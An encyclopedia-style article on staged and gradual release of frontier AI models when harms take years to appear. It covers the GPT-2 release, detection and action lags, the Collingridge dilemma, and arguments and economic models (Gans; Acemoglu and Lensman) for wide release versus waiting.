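# Gradual deployment of frontier AI when harms take years to appear

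## What staged release, delayed harm and withdrawal mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, computer code and images, and people use them for tasks such as programming, tutoring and conversation. A model leaves the frontier when a stronger one appears, though many people may go on using it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for models whose abilities could threaten public safety, but they advised regulators to assume that each new generation might qualify. In EU law the usual term is "general-purpose AI model", which also covers weaker models.

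In a general release, a developer makes a finished model available at once to anyone who accepts its terms. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a growing set of users or uses in steps, and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or reverse. A rollout that widens on a fixed timetable, whatever happens along the way, is a slow general release because the developer makes no such decisions.

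### What a developer can stage

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders study the model more but leave the developer with less control over its use. A developer can widen access along several dimensions, one at a time or together.

The most obvious way to stage a release is by number of users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a release that begins with a small, selected group of businesses. They all use a service where the provider can update or shut down every copy if a problem appears.

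A developer can also stage release by type of user. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of auditors and expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws) getting access before the public. The choice of early users affects what the developer learns. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that staged release may not reveal all uses of a model, and proposes that a neutral board pick the early users. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting users into tiers by purpose (learning, exploration, frontier work) and putting regulators in charge of the tiers.

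A provider can also limit a release by permitted use, allowing only the purposes and settings for which it has tested the model. It can stage capabilities too, first releasing the model as a service that answers questions and only later adding a search engine, control of a computer, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data.

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and run it. Gipiškis and colleagues describe developers who offer hosted access first and publish the weights once they are confident that the risk is minimal. Weights can become public before the developer intends. Solaiman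 reports that the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version in 2022. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

Withdrawal means ending access to a deployed model for some or all users. The provider of a hosted model can do this from its own servers. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot, because copies sit on machines it does not control. Irreversibility is the degree to which the use of a system cannot be undone once its harm is known, and it is greatest for open weights. The use of hosted models is also partly irreversible, because people and firms arrange their work around them, even though the provider could technically switch them off.

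The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes staged access among its safety measures, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives the example of offering API access to registered users first, then widening access after successful post-deployment monitoring. This monitoring means collecting data on use, incidents and effects after release. Developers also write their own rules in safety frameworks, which are published documents that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and to conditions for halting.

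### The GPT-2 release of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it, on 14 February 2019. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding that version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and was publishing a much smaller one instead. It called the decision an experiment and did not yet mention stages. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had moved to "staged release" in May.

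OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months: 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Between releases, it worked with four outside research groups, tested ways to detect machine-written text and watched online forums for plans to misuse the model. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to release the full model, but it went ahead with the release in November.

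In November OpenAI reported what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

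The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because Solaiman and colleagues relied largely on public forums and conceded that state-backed groups were much harder to observe. Withholding GPT-2 was also becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and by November other developers had released larger models.

GPT-2's release also differed from what staged release usually means now, which is opening a model to a wider audience in steps. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model, and anyone could download each one as it appeared. Because it published the weights each time, OpenAI could continue or pause after each step but could not withdraw a version it had already released.

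OpenAI has since changed its account of the GPT-2 release. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first decision on GPT-2 as an instance of "outsized caution" and contrasts it with iterative deployment, OpenAI's later principle of releasing successive systems and learning from each. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disagreed, saying it was fully consistent with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025).

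### Latency, detection lag and action lag

How long a pause between steps must be depends on how slowly the harm appears. The delay between a release and a remedy has three parts. Latency is the time from first use to the harm. Detection lag is the time from the harm to evidence good enough to act on. Action lag is the time from that evidence to a restriction or withdrawal.

Cars were on the road for years before there were enough of them to pollute a city's air (latency). It took more years for scientists to link the pollution to exhaust firmly enough to support a law (detection lag). Reducing the pollution then had to wait for rules, for cleaner engines and for the old cars to wear out (action lag). As the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", and the cleanup came afterwards.

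Better research shortens the detection lag, and clear powers to intervene shorten the action lag, but regulators cannot shorten the latency of a harm such as a skill that takes three years to fade. A developer that reviews a release after six months can catch only harms whose latency and detection lag total less than six months. People who start using a system during the action lag do so after someone already knows it is harmful.

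More users can make up for some of this delay, though not all of it. Learning by use means discovering harms because people use the system, so more use brings more information. Suppose a chatbot provokes a crisis in one user in 100,000 during the first week. A trial with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of producing no cases, while a release to a million should produce about ten. Learning by waiting means discovering harms as time passes, however many people use the system. If the same chatbot provoked these crises in the fifth year instead, the first week would reveal none of them, even with a million users.

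### Three kinds of delayed harm

Some delayed harm builds up in individual users and depends on how long each person has used the system. Someone who lets a model draft every letter may write worse after some years, and someone who confides in a chatbot every night may come to depend on it. Following a few thousand users for long enough could in principle reveal this kind of harm.

Other harms appear only when a whole society uses the system. One student who hands in a machine-written essay changes little, but if most students do it, teachers may stop setting essays and employers may stop trusting grades, which affects even students who never used the model. Smog was a similar harm, since a hundred cars do not produce it. Running a small release for longer will not reveal harms of this kind.

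A model can also have dangers at release that people discover only later. Anderljung and colleagues describe how people make a model more capable after release by fine-tuning it, discovering that step-by-step reasoning helps it solve harder problems, or connecting it to tools such as calculators and search engines. A risk assessment done at release then describes a weaker system than the one in use. Faults can also stay hidden, as when a user found a string of characters that made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction in an undocumented way years after its first deployment. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that developers regularly repeat a light version of the risk assessment, for example every three months.

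Hidden dangers can take a long time to discover, but harm may follow within hours once someone finds the flaw. Learning from use helps most with these dangers because more users will try more things. OpenAI says that after it opened its API in June 2020, misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, stated the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody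 could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. By the time these effects were plain, so much else had developed around the car that changing it meant changing many other things.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, as he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, the mistake does little harm, and they can undo that harm quickly. In terms of the lags, this means all three should be short. When a release has delayed harms, people cannot discover the mistake quickly, though they may still be able to correct it quickly once they do. Genus and Stirling (2018) point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also had other remedies, including keeping several technical options open so that society does not come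 to rely on one.

Croy objected that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, no one could have priced air monitoring for a kind of pollution no one expected. Some ability to predict is therefore still necessary, if only to judge whether mistakes are likely to be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy concluded that some, but not all, of the options under development should be easy to correct.

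The dilemma is also less absolute in practice than in theory. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, especially when a new product caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from combustion. They have had more trouble when the risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or when the innovation's capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. Both conditions apply to general-purpose AI.

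### Three views

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with a frontier model whose slow effects are unknown. Some think developers should release it widely and correct what goes wrong, because they can learn how to correct problems only from its use. Others think developers should wait until the risk is better understood, because some mistakes can't be corrected. Still others think developers should expand access in steps, with a limit on how fast the number of users or uses may grow. Economists have built models relevant to each view.

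Much of the disagreement is about a few questions. Can a limited release reveal harms that take years to appear, or only quicker ones? What have studies of users found so far, and what would post-deployment monitoring miss? Can a provider still withdraw a system once people depend on it? Who can order a halt, the developer under its own safety framework or a government? A government could, for instance, act on the ground of unreasonable risk, a legal standard that lets an authority bar or remove a product whose risk is too great given its benefits.

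## The case for releasing widely and correcting what goes wrong

People defend wide release with two arguments that are easy to confuse. OpenAI argues that developers learn from how people use a system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI spreads through society slowly, which gives institutions time to adapt. The two arguments are in tension because rapid adoption helps developers learn faster but makes it harder for institutions to adapt.

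### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy rests on its belief that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Lessons from each system should then help with the next, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump and thought it could prepare only by practising on weaker systems, which is how it now explains its caution over GPT-2.

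OpenAI expects three benefits from releasing this way: it learns about threats from real use, society gets time to adjust, and people get useful technology sooner. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* put the last point more strongly, describing AGI's upside as so great that stopping its development was neither possible nor desirable.

The company has kept the policy since then but has added qualifications. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" in OpenAI's *Ten years* and said it had become the industry standard. TechRadar reported that he promised in his 2026 statement of principles that "We will learn quickly and course correct". In September 2026 he told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that "caution, care is extremely warranted", because models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. On 30 November,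 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

OpenAI has also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it might test the model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. According to Fortune, he argues that the policy favors release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A delayed harm would not meet that standard for years, however serious it later became.

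OpenAI's most recent evidence for the policy comes from a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff noticed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. That is a good argument for trying a model in real work, but only OpenAI's own staff were using this one. The faults were also in the model's actions, which monitors could record as they happened, rather than in effects on users that take years to build up.

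### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish new AI methods, such as better language models, from the products companies build with them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption takes longer because firms have to learn where a tool is reliable, reorganise work around it and retrain people. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

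Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already identified. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures are one reason why new methods are so slow to be used in important decisions. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as scoring criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

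They see a similar pattern with generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts this part of their case. Unemployment in the United States was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation.

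Work hours are a poor guide to harms that build up in individuals, though. A lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, while a bank may need ten years to reorganise itself around AI. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who have access to software don't necessarily use it, and that they need time to change their habits. This is more convincing for office work than for conversation, which requires no new skill. Slow adoption therefore protects better against a decline in a profession's skills than against emotional dependence.

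Slow adoption doesn't help against deliberate misuse either, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, and nobody restricted access to computers. For AI, they recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more research on how people misuse AI.

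Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach to gates, which are rules requiring developers to get permission or prove safety before release. Their 2025 essay draws on the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who had compared several ways to govern new technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that acting before release suits AI badly, because nobody can establish its risks that early. They think liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterwards, works better, though victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They also doubt that gates would remain effective, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread. But they concede that limiting access to advanced systems may help in the short run, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to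 prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay recommended resilience mainly against catastrophes. In a 2025 guide for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they said it is also important against more diffuse risks, where institutions must "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" rather than try to prevent all harm. But institutions can react only to a harm that somebody has noticed and traced to its source. Their own account of social media shows how hard this can be. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, researchers still disagree about whether the critics are right, and regulators have been slow to act. A car crash, by contrast, is visible at once and usually has an identifiable cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media, but most delayed harms are of the social media kind.

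### Gans's model of learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans puts the learning argument into mathematical form. A single planner acting for society chooses the share of people, x, who use AI in each of two periods, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If the AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage d, which is greater than b, so the planner would want to stop using an AI known to be harmful. At the start, the planner believes the AI is harmful with probability μ. A gain in the second period is worth δ times as much as the same gain now, where δ is less than 1.

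The planner learns only from use. If the AI is harmful, the chance of seeing the harm before the second period equals the share adopting. With 30% adoption the planner has a 30% chance of finding out, and with full adoption the planner is certain to. A harmless AI never causes a false alarm. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident and revises the probability of harm down to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)].

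Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who cannot learn compares the benefit, b, with the expected damage, μd, and adopts if μ is at most b/d, or 0.25.

Now suppose μ is 0.3 and the planner learns from the first period whether the AI is harmful. Expected damage in that period is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the benefit is 1, so full adoption loses 0.2 on average. There is a 70% chance that the AI is not harmful, in which case people keep using it and gain 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 today. If it is harmful, the planner withdraws it and the second period brings neither gain nor loss. The total expected value is −0.2 + (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.43, compared with zero for never adopting. Adopting is better despite the expected first-period loss because the planner can act on what it learns.

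In general, full adoption is worthwhile if b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is at least zero. Solving for μ gives

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39, in this example. For any μ between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner should release the AI to everyone even though its expected damage in the first period exceeds its benefit.

A small trial is of little use in this model. If 10% of people adopt when μ is 0.3 and no harm appears, the probability of harm falls only to 0.28, which is still above 0.25, so the planner would not continue. At least 22% must adopt before seeing no harm could change the decision. This follows from Gans's assumption that the chance of detection rises in proportion to adoption. In reality, a well-run trial with 1% of users would almost certainly detect a common side effect that appears quickly, without exposing everyone else.

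### When adoption cannot be reversed

Gans also considers the opposite case, in which the planner can never reduce adoption. Anyone who adopts in the first period must then continue in the second, even if the AI turns out to be harmful. Adopting still produces information, but it now locks people into possible damage. The best first-period share becomes

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)],

unless the formula gives more than 1, in which case everybody adopts, or μ is so high that not adopting at all is better. With μ = 0.2, it gives 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69%. The table shows the best first-period adoption for several values of μ.

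| Probability of harm (μ) | No learning | Learning, reversible | Learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Being able to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. At μ = 0.2, a planner who could not learn would adopt fully, while one who can learn keeps 31% of people out in case bad news arrives. At μ = 0.27, the planner who can learn accepts some expected loss to find out more. Above about 0.286, the planner does not adopt at all.

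These figures come from re-solving Gans's equations, because his January 2024 draft contains algebra slips. The draft gives the reversible cut-off as 0.61 instead of 0.39, and the irreversible one as 0.33 instead of 0.286. The corrections shrink the range in which a pessimist should adopt, but Gans's main conclusions still hold. He repeats those conclusions in the abstract of the published version (Gans 2025, *Economic Policy*).

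The case for early release disappears if people can learn about the harm without using the AI. At μ = 0.3, waiting one period for a conclusive laboratory result is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, more than the 0.43 from releasing at once. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in Economic Policy, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it. Gans thinks laboratory studies work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the outcome depends on how people respond. For example, a study might find that AI makes students less motivated but miss the better teaching that schools later develop with it.

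The model assumes that the warning arrives before the planner's next decision and that, in the reversible case, withdrawal is complete and free. These assumptions are its weak points when harms are delayed. Gans himself doubts the second. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he wrote that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse, and recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This is closer to staged release than to the full adoption his reversible model favours.

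The model also connects the learning argument with Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, which amounts to reducing the damage, d. If better preparation cut d from 4 to 2, the reversible cut-off would rise from 0.39 to 0.66. Release would be safer, but society would gain less from discovering the harm early. Gans therefore treats preparing for harm and adopting quickly to learn about it as substitutes.

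### Users who did not agree to an experiment

If developers release a system partly to discover its harms, its users are taking part in an experiment. They cannot give informed consent to a harm that nobody has identified, even if they accepted the terms of service. Other people, like the honest students whose grades employers no longer trust, are harmed without using the system. Gans's planner adds up gains and losses across society, so a benefit to one person can offset an injury to another, even if the injured person never agreed to the risk.

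Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let developers rapidly scale up the experiments that AI systems might need to gain new knowledge, such as drug trials and tests of economic policy. The same reasoning applies to experiments on the effects of AI itself.

Defenders of wide release can answer that holding a system back also affects people who had no say. Gans cites studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers, who would lose most from a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This reply is strong for adults who know that the long-term effects are uncertain and can stop when they like. It is much weaker for children, and it does not apply to people harmed by someone else's use.

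### Liability and firms that do not bear the damage

Gans's planner counts all the damage, whereas a company has reason to count only the part it pays for. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that adoption is inefficient when firms do not take all social damage into account. Firms may also do too little to discover harm, since they could lose a profitable product if they found it. So even if society would gain from a wide release, a company's decision to release may be wrong.

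The usual reply is to make companies pay for the damage they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stop competing to cut corners on safety once regulation makes them bear the costs. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and later prepared to shut down. The example only partly supports their argument, because revoking a licence stops a product rather than charging the company for damage.

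Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares liability with other remedies. Two versions of a technology compete, and nobody knows at first whether either is harmful. Once one proves harmful, a government can ban further research on it, ban its use, tax its use by the amount of the harm, or hold firms liable for damage afterwards. A research ban does worst because people keep using the harmful version. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use because it lets firms improve the harmful version until its benefits exceed its damage. Liability does at least as well as the tax because firms that expect to pay later also take unproven harm into account, whereas the tax covers only known harm.

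This ranking holds for moderate harms, where an improved version would be worth using despite the damage. If the damage exceeds the improved version's benefits, the case for a ban becomes stronger. Liability also works less well when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it does, and Gans admits that it is fairly optimistic to assume governments can impose liability at all.

Delayed harm makes these problems worse. Someone whose writing deteriorated over six years of using models from three companies would find it hard to prove that any of them was responsible, let alone which one. One of the companies might also have closed by then. Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

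Some economists would combine correction with regulatory approval. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes on harm are not enough because developers differ in how risky they believe their systems are, and regulators cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a supervised trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether the system may be released or must be withdrawn.

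## The case for waiting until the risk is better understood

Some people want a regulator or independent testers to approve a release before many people use it if it might do irreversible damage. This view applies the precautionary principle, which Winter and Bullock describe in *Radical Optionality* as the idea that governments should act decisively against potentially catastrophic risks even without scientific certainty about them. Supporters argue that a government that delays a safe system can still allow it later, losing only the benefits of the years between, but may be unable to reverse the release of a harmful one.

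Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to remove language models once they have adopted them, even if it later becomes clear that the models harm students' learning.

### Who wants to wait

The mildest proposals would require approval or testing before release. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft law published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems, and would ban the worst of them. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the US Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*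 (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, as *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported.

Approval could also come before a developer trains a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually get permission. Regulators already require such permission for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

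Acemoglu and Lensman would restrict only certain uses, keeping a new technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen. They see a similar idea in the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The broadest proposals would stop development itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement has 71,390 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, as well as religious leaders and politicians of left and right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Senator Bernie Sanders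 unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Most of these proposals respond to sudden catastrophes and loss of control, and they fit slow harms less well. A test before release cannot measure how five years of use affect a person. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends prioritizing assessment before deployment when a risk is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, and judges urgency partly by the harm already occurring. That criterion may underrate harms that take years to appear. A halt on development would also leave today's chatbots in use, although it would let researchers finish a long study of a model before a newer one replaced it.

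### A disaster that may or may not be coming

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the most detailed economic argument for going slowly. In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The term covers harms as different as mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that weakens democracy.

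A planner acting for society begins with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If it is, the chance that it arrives in any one year is λ. With λ = 0.05, the average wait is 20 years. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, and after t years the probability has fallen to

μe^(−λt) / [μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ].

When a disaster arrives, each sector using the new technology suffers damage every year equal to δ times its output. The planner returns a sector to the old technology if possible, but with probability η the sector cannot switch back and the damage continues forever. Because the damage is proportional to output, it grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

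Before any disaster, the planner switches a sector if the extra output this year is larger than the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year that leaves the sector stuck (μ × λ × η), multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on.

Sectors differ in how much damage they would do, so the least harmful ones switch first. The planner switches every sector whose δ is below a threshold L. If the two technologies were equally productive at the start and R is the new one's productivity divided by the old one's today, then

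L = 1 + (ρ − gₙ) × [(1 − 1/R) / (μλη) − (1/R) / (ρ − gₒ)],

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates because the limit on the extra damage the planner will risk has μ in its denominator. Once μ is small, halving it roughly doubles that limit. When μ falls from 20% to 10%, there may still be no sectors that should adopt the technology, but when it falls from 5% to 2.5%, a large share of the economy can.

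The acceleration depends on sectors differing in harm. If they instead differ in how much they benefit, adoption can slow as it spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman show this in their *Online Appendix* (2024) for the case where both technologies grow equally fast and the risk is already low.

### How slowly adoption should grow

To illustrate the model, Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at 0.2, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. They set λ at 0.05 and η at 0.5, so half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output, and the discount rate is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%.

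After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 0.084 and the new technology is 12.7% more productive, so R is 1.127. The first term in the square brackets is 0.113/0.0021, or about 53.7, and the second is about 44.3. Their difference times 0.014 is 0.13, so L is 1.13. Only sectors with damage between 1 and 1.13 times output, about 3% of all sectors, should have switched.

In a sector in the middle of the range, damage would be three times output. If the old technology produces 1 unit a year, switching in year 20 gains 0.13 units. Getting stuck in a disaster would mean losing 211 units in today's value, and the chance of that is about 0.2% a year, so the expected loss is 0.44 units. Because this is more than the gain, the sector should wait until about year 35.

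The table shows the results of solving the formula for other years, for a technology growing at 2.6% and for one growing at 3.8%.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

At 2.6% growth, the first sector switches in about year 18 and the last in about year 43. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 article gives about 40 years for full adoption, and almost 60 at 3.8% growth. It keeps the calibration of their 2023 working paper but corrects the condition for acceleration. The working paper required the new technology's growth advantage to be large enough, but the article requires it to be below a limit that rises over time.

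These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The next table changes one assumption at a time in the 2.6% case.

| Assumption | First sector switches | Last sector switches |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | year 18 | year 43 |
| New technology starts 10% more productive | year 10 | year 39 |
| Disaster takes 40 years on average, not 20 | year 15 | year 51 |
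| One sector in ten gets stuck, not half | year 6 | year 22 |

If a disaster would take longer to appear, the planner in the model switches the first sectors to AI sooner, because the damage is further away, but switches the last ones later, because a decade without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety. For delayed harms, the model therefore supports a longer period of caution about the most dangerous uses rather than simply a later start.

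Being able to reverse adoption matters more than either of the other changes. If developers and regulators could make most uses of AI easy to undo, they could safely cut the wait roughly in half.

### Why a faster technology can call for slower adoption

A more promising technology justifies faster adoption only in the first 20 years or so. The technology growing at 3.8% gains an advantage over the old one sooner, and its first sector switches in about year 9. But from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than would be using the slower-growing technology.

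This happens because damage grows with the technology. A yearly loss that grows at 2.6% forever, discounted at 4%, has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71, times the first year's loss. At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. The loss from getting stuck is therefore far larger. Delay matters less, because much of the technology's value lies in the distant future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

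The result would reverse if damage stayed constant as the technology improved. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the appendix that faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and that adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. But they argue that many feared dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities, since a model that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

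Improvements in AI may not always call for more delay, because some slow harms depend little on how capable the model is. A student who never writes an essay loses much the same practice whether the model's essays are good or excellent. Emotional dependence is more likely to grow with capability if better models make more absorbing companions.

### Why firms adopt too soon, and the sandbox

Firms in the model decide as the planner does, but count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm bears the square root of the total damage, so if the damage would be four times a sector's output, firms count only twice the output. In the 2.6% case, firms would adopt the technology in 7% of sectors by year 20 and 92% by year 30, when the planner would want it in 29%. Every sector would have it by about year 31, some 12 years earlier than the planner would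 want.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order, with some of the most harmful uses coming first. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so such a company might be among the first to use AI to spread it. A tax on all uses of AI would delay every firm but could not change the order in which they adopt it. Separate taxes for each sector could, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the damage AI could do in each.

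Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", a term that usually means a supervised trial but that they use for a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses. Sectors whose potential damage is below a chosen level may adopt the technology freely, and all others must wait until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

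The regulator has to choose which sectors to bar and when to lift the ban. A longer ban stops more firms from adopting too early, but also holds back sectors that are ready. In the 2.6% case, if a regulator barred the more harmful half of sectors until year 39, the least harmful of these would wait about four years too long, and the most harmful would still adopt about four years too early. Without the ban, firms in those sectors would adopt between about years 27 and 31.

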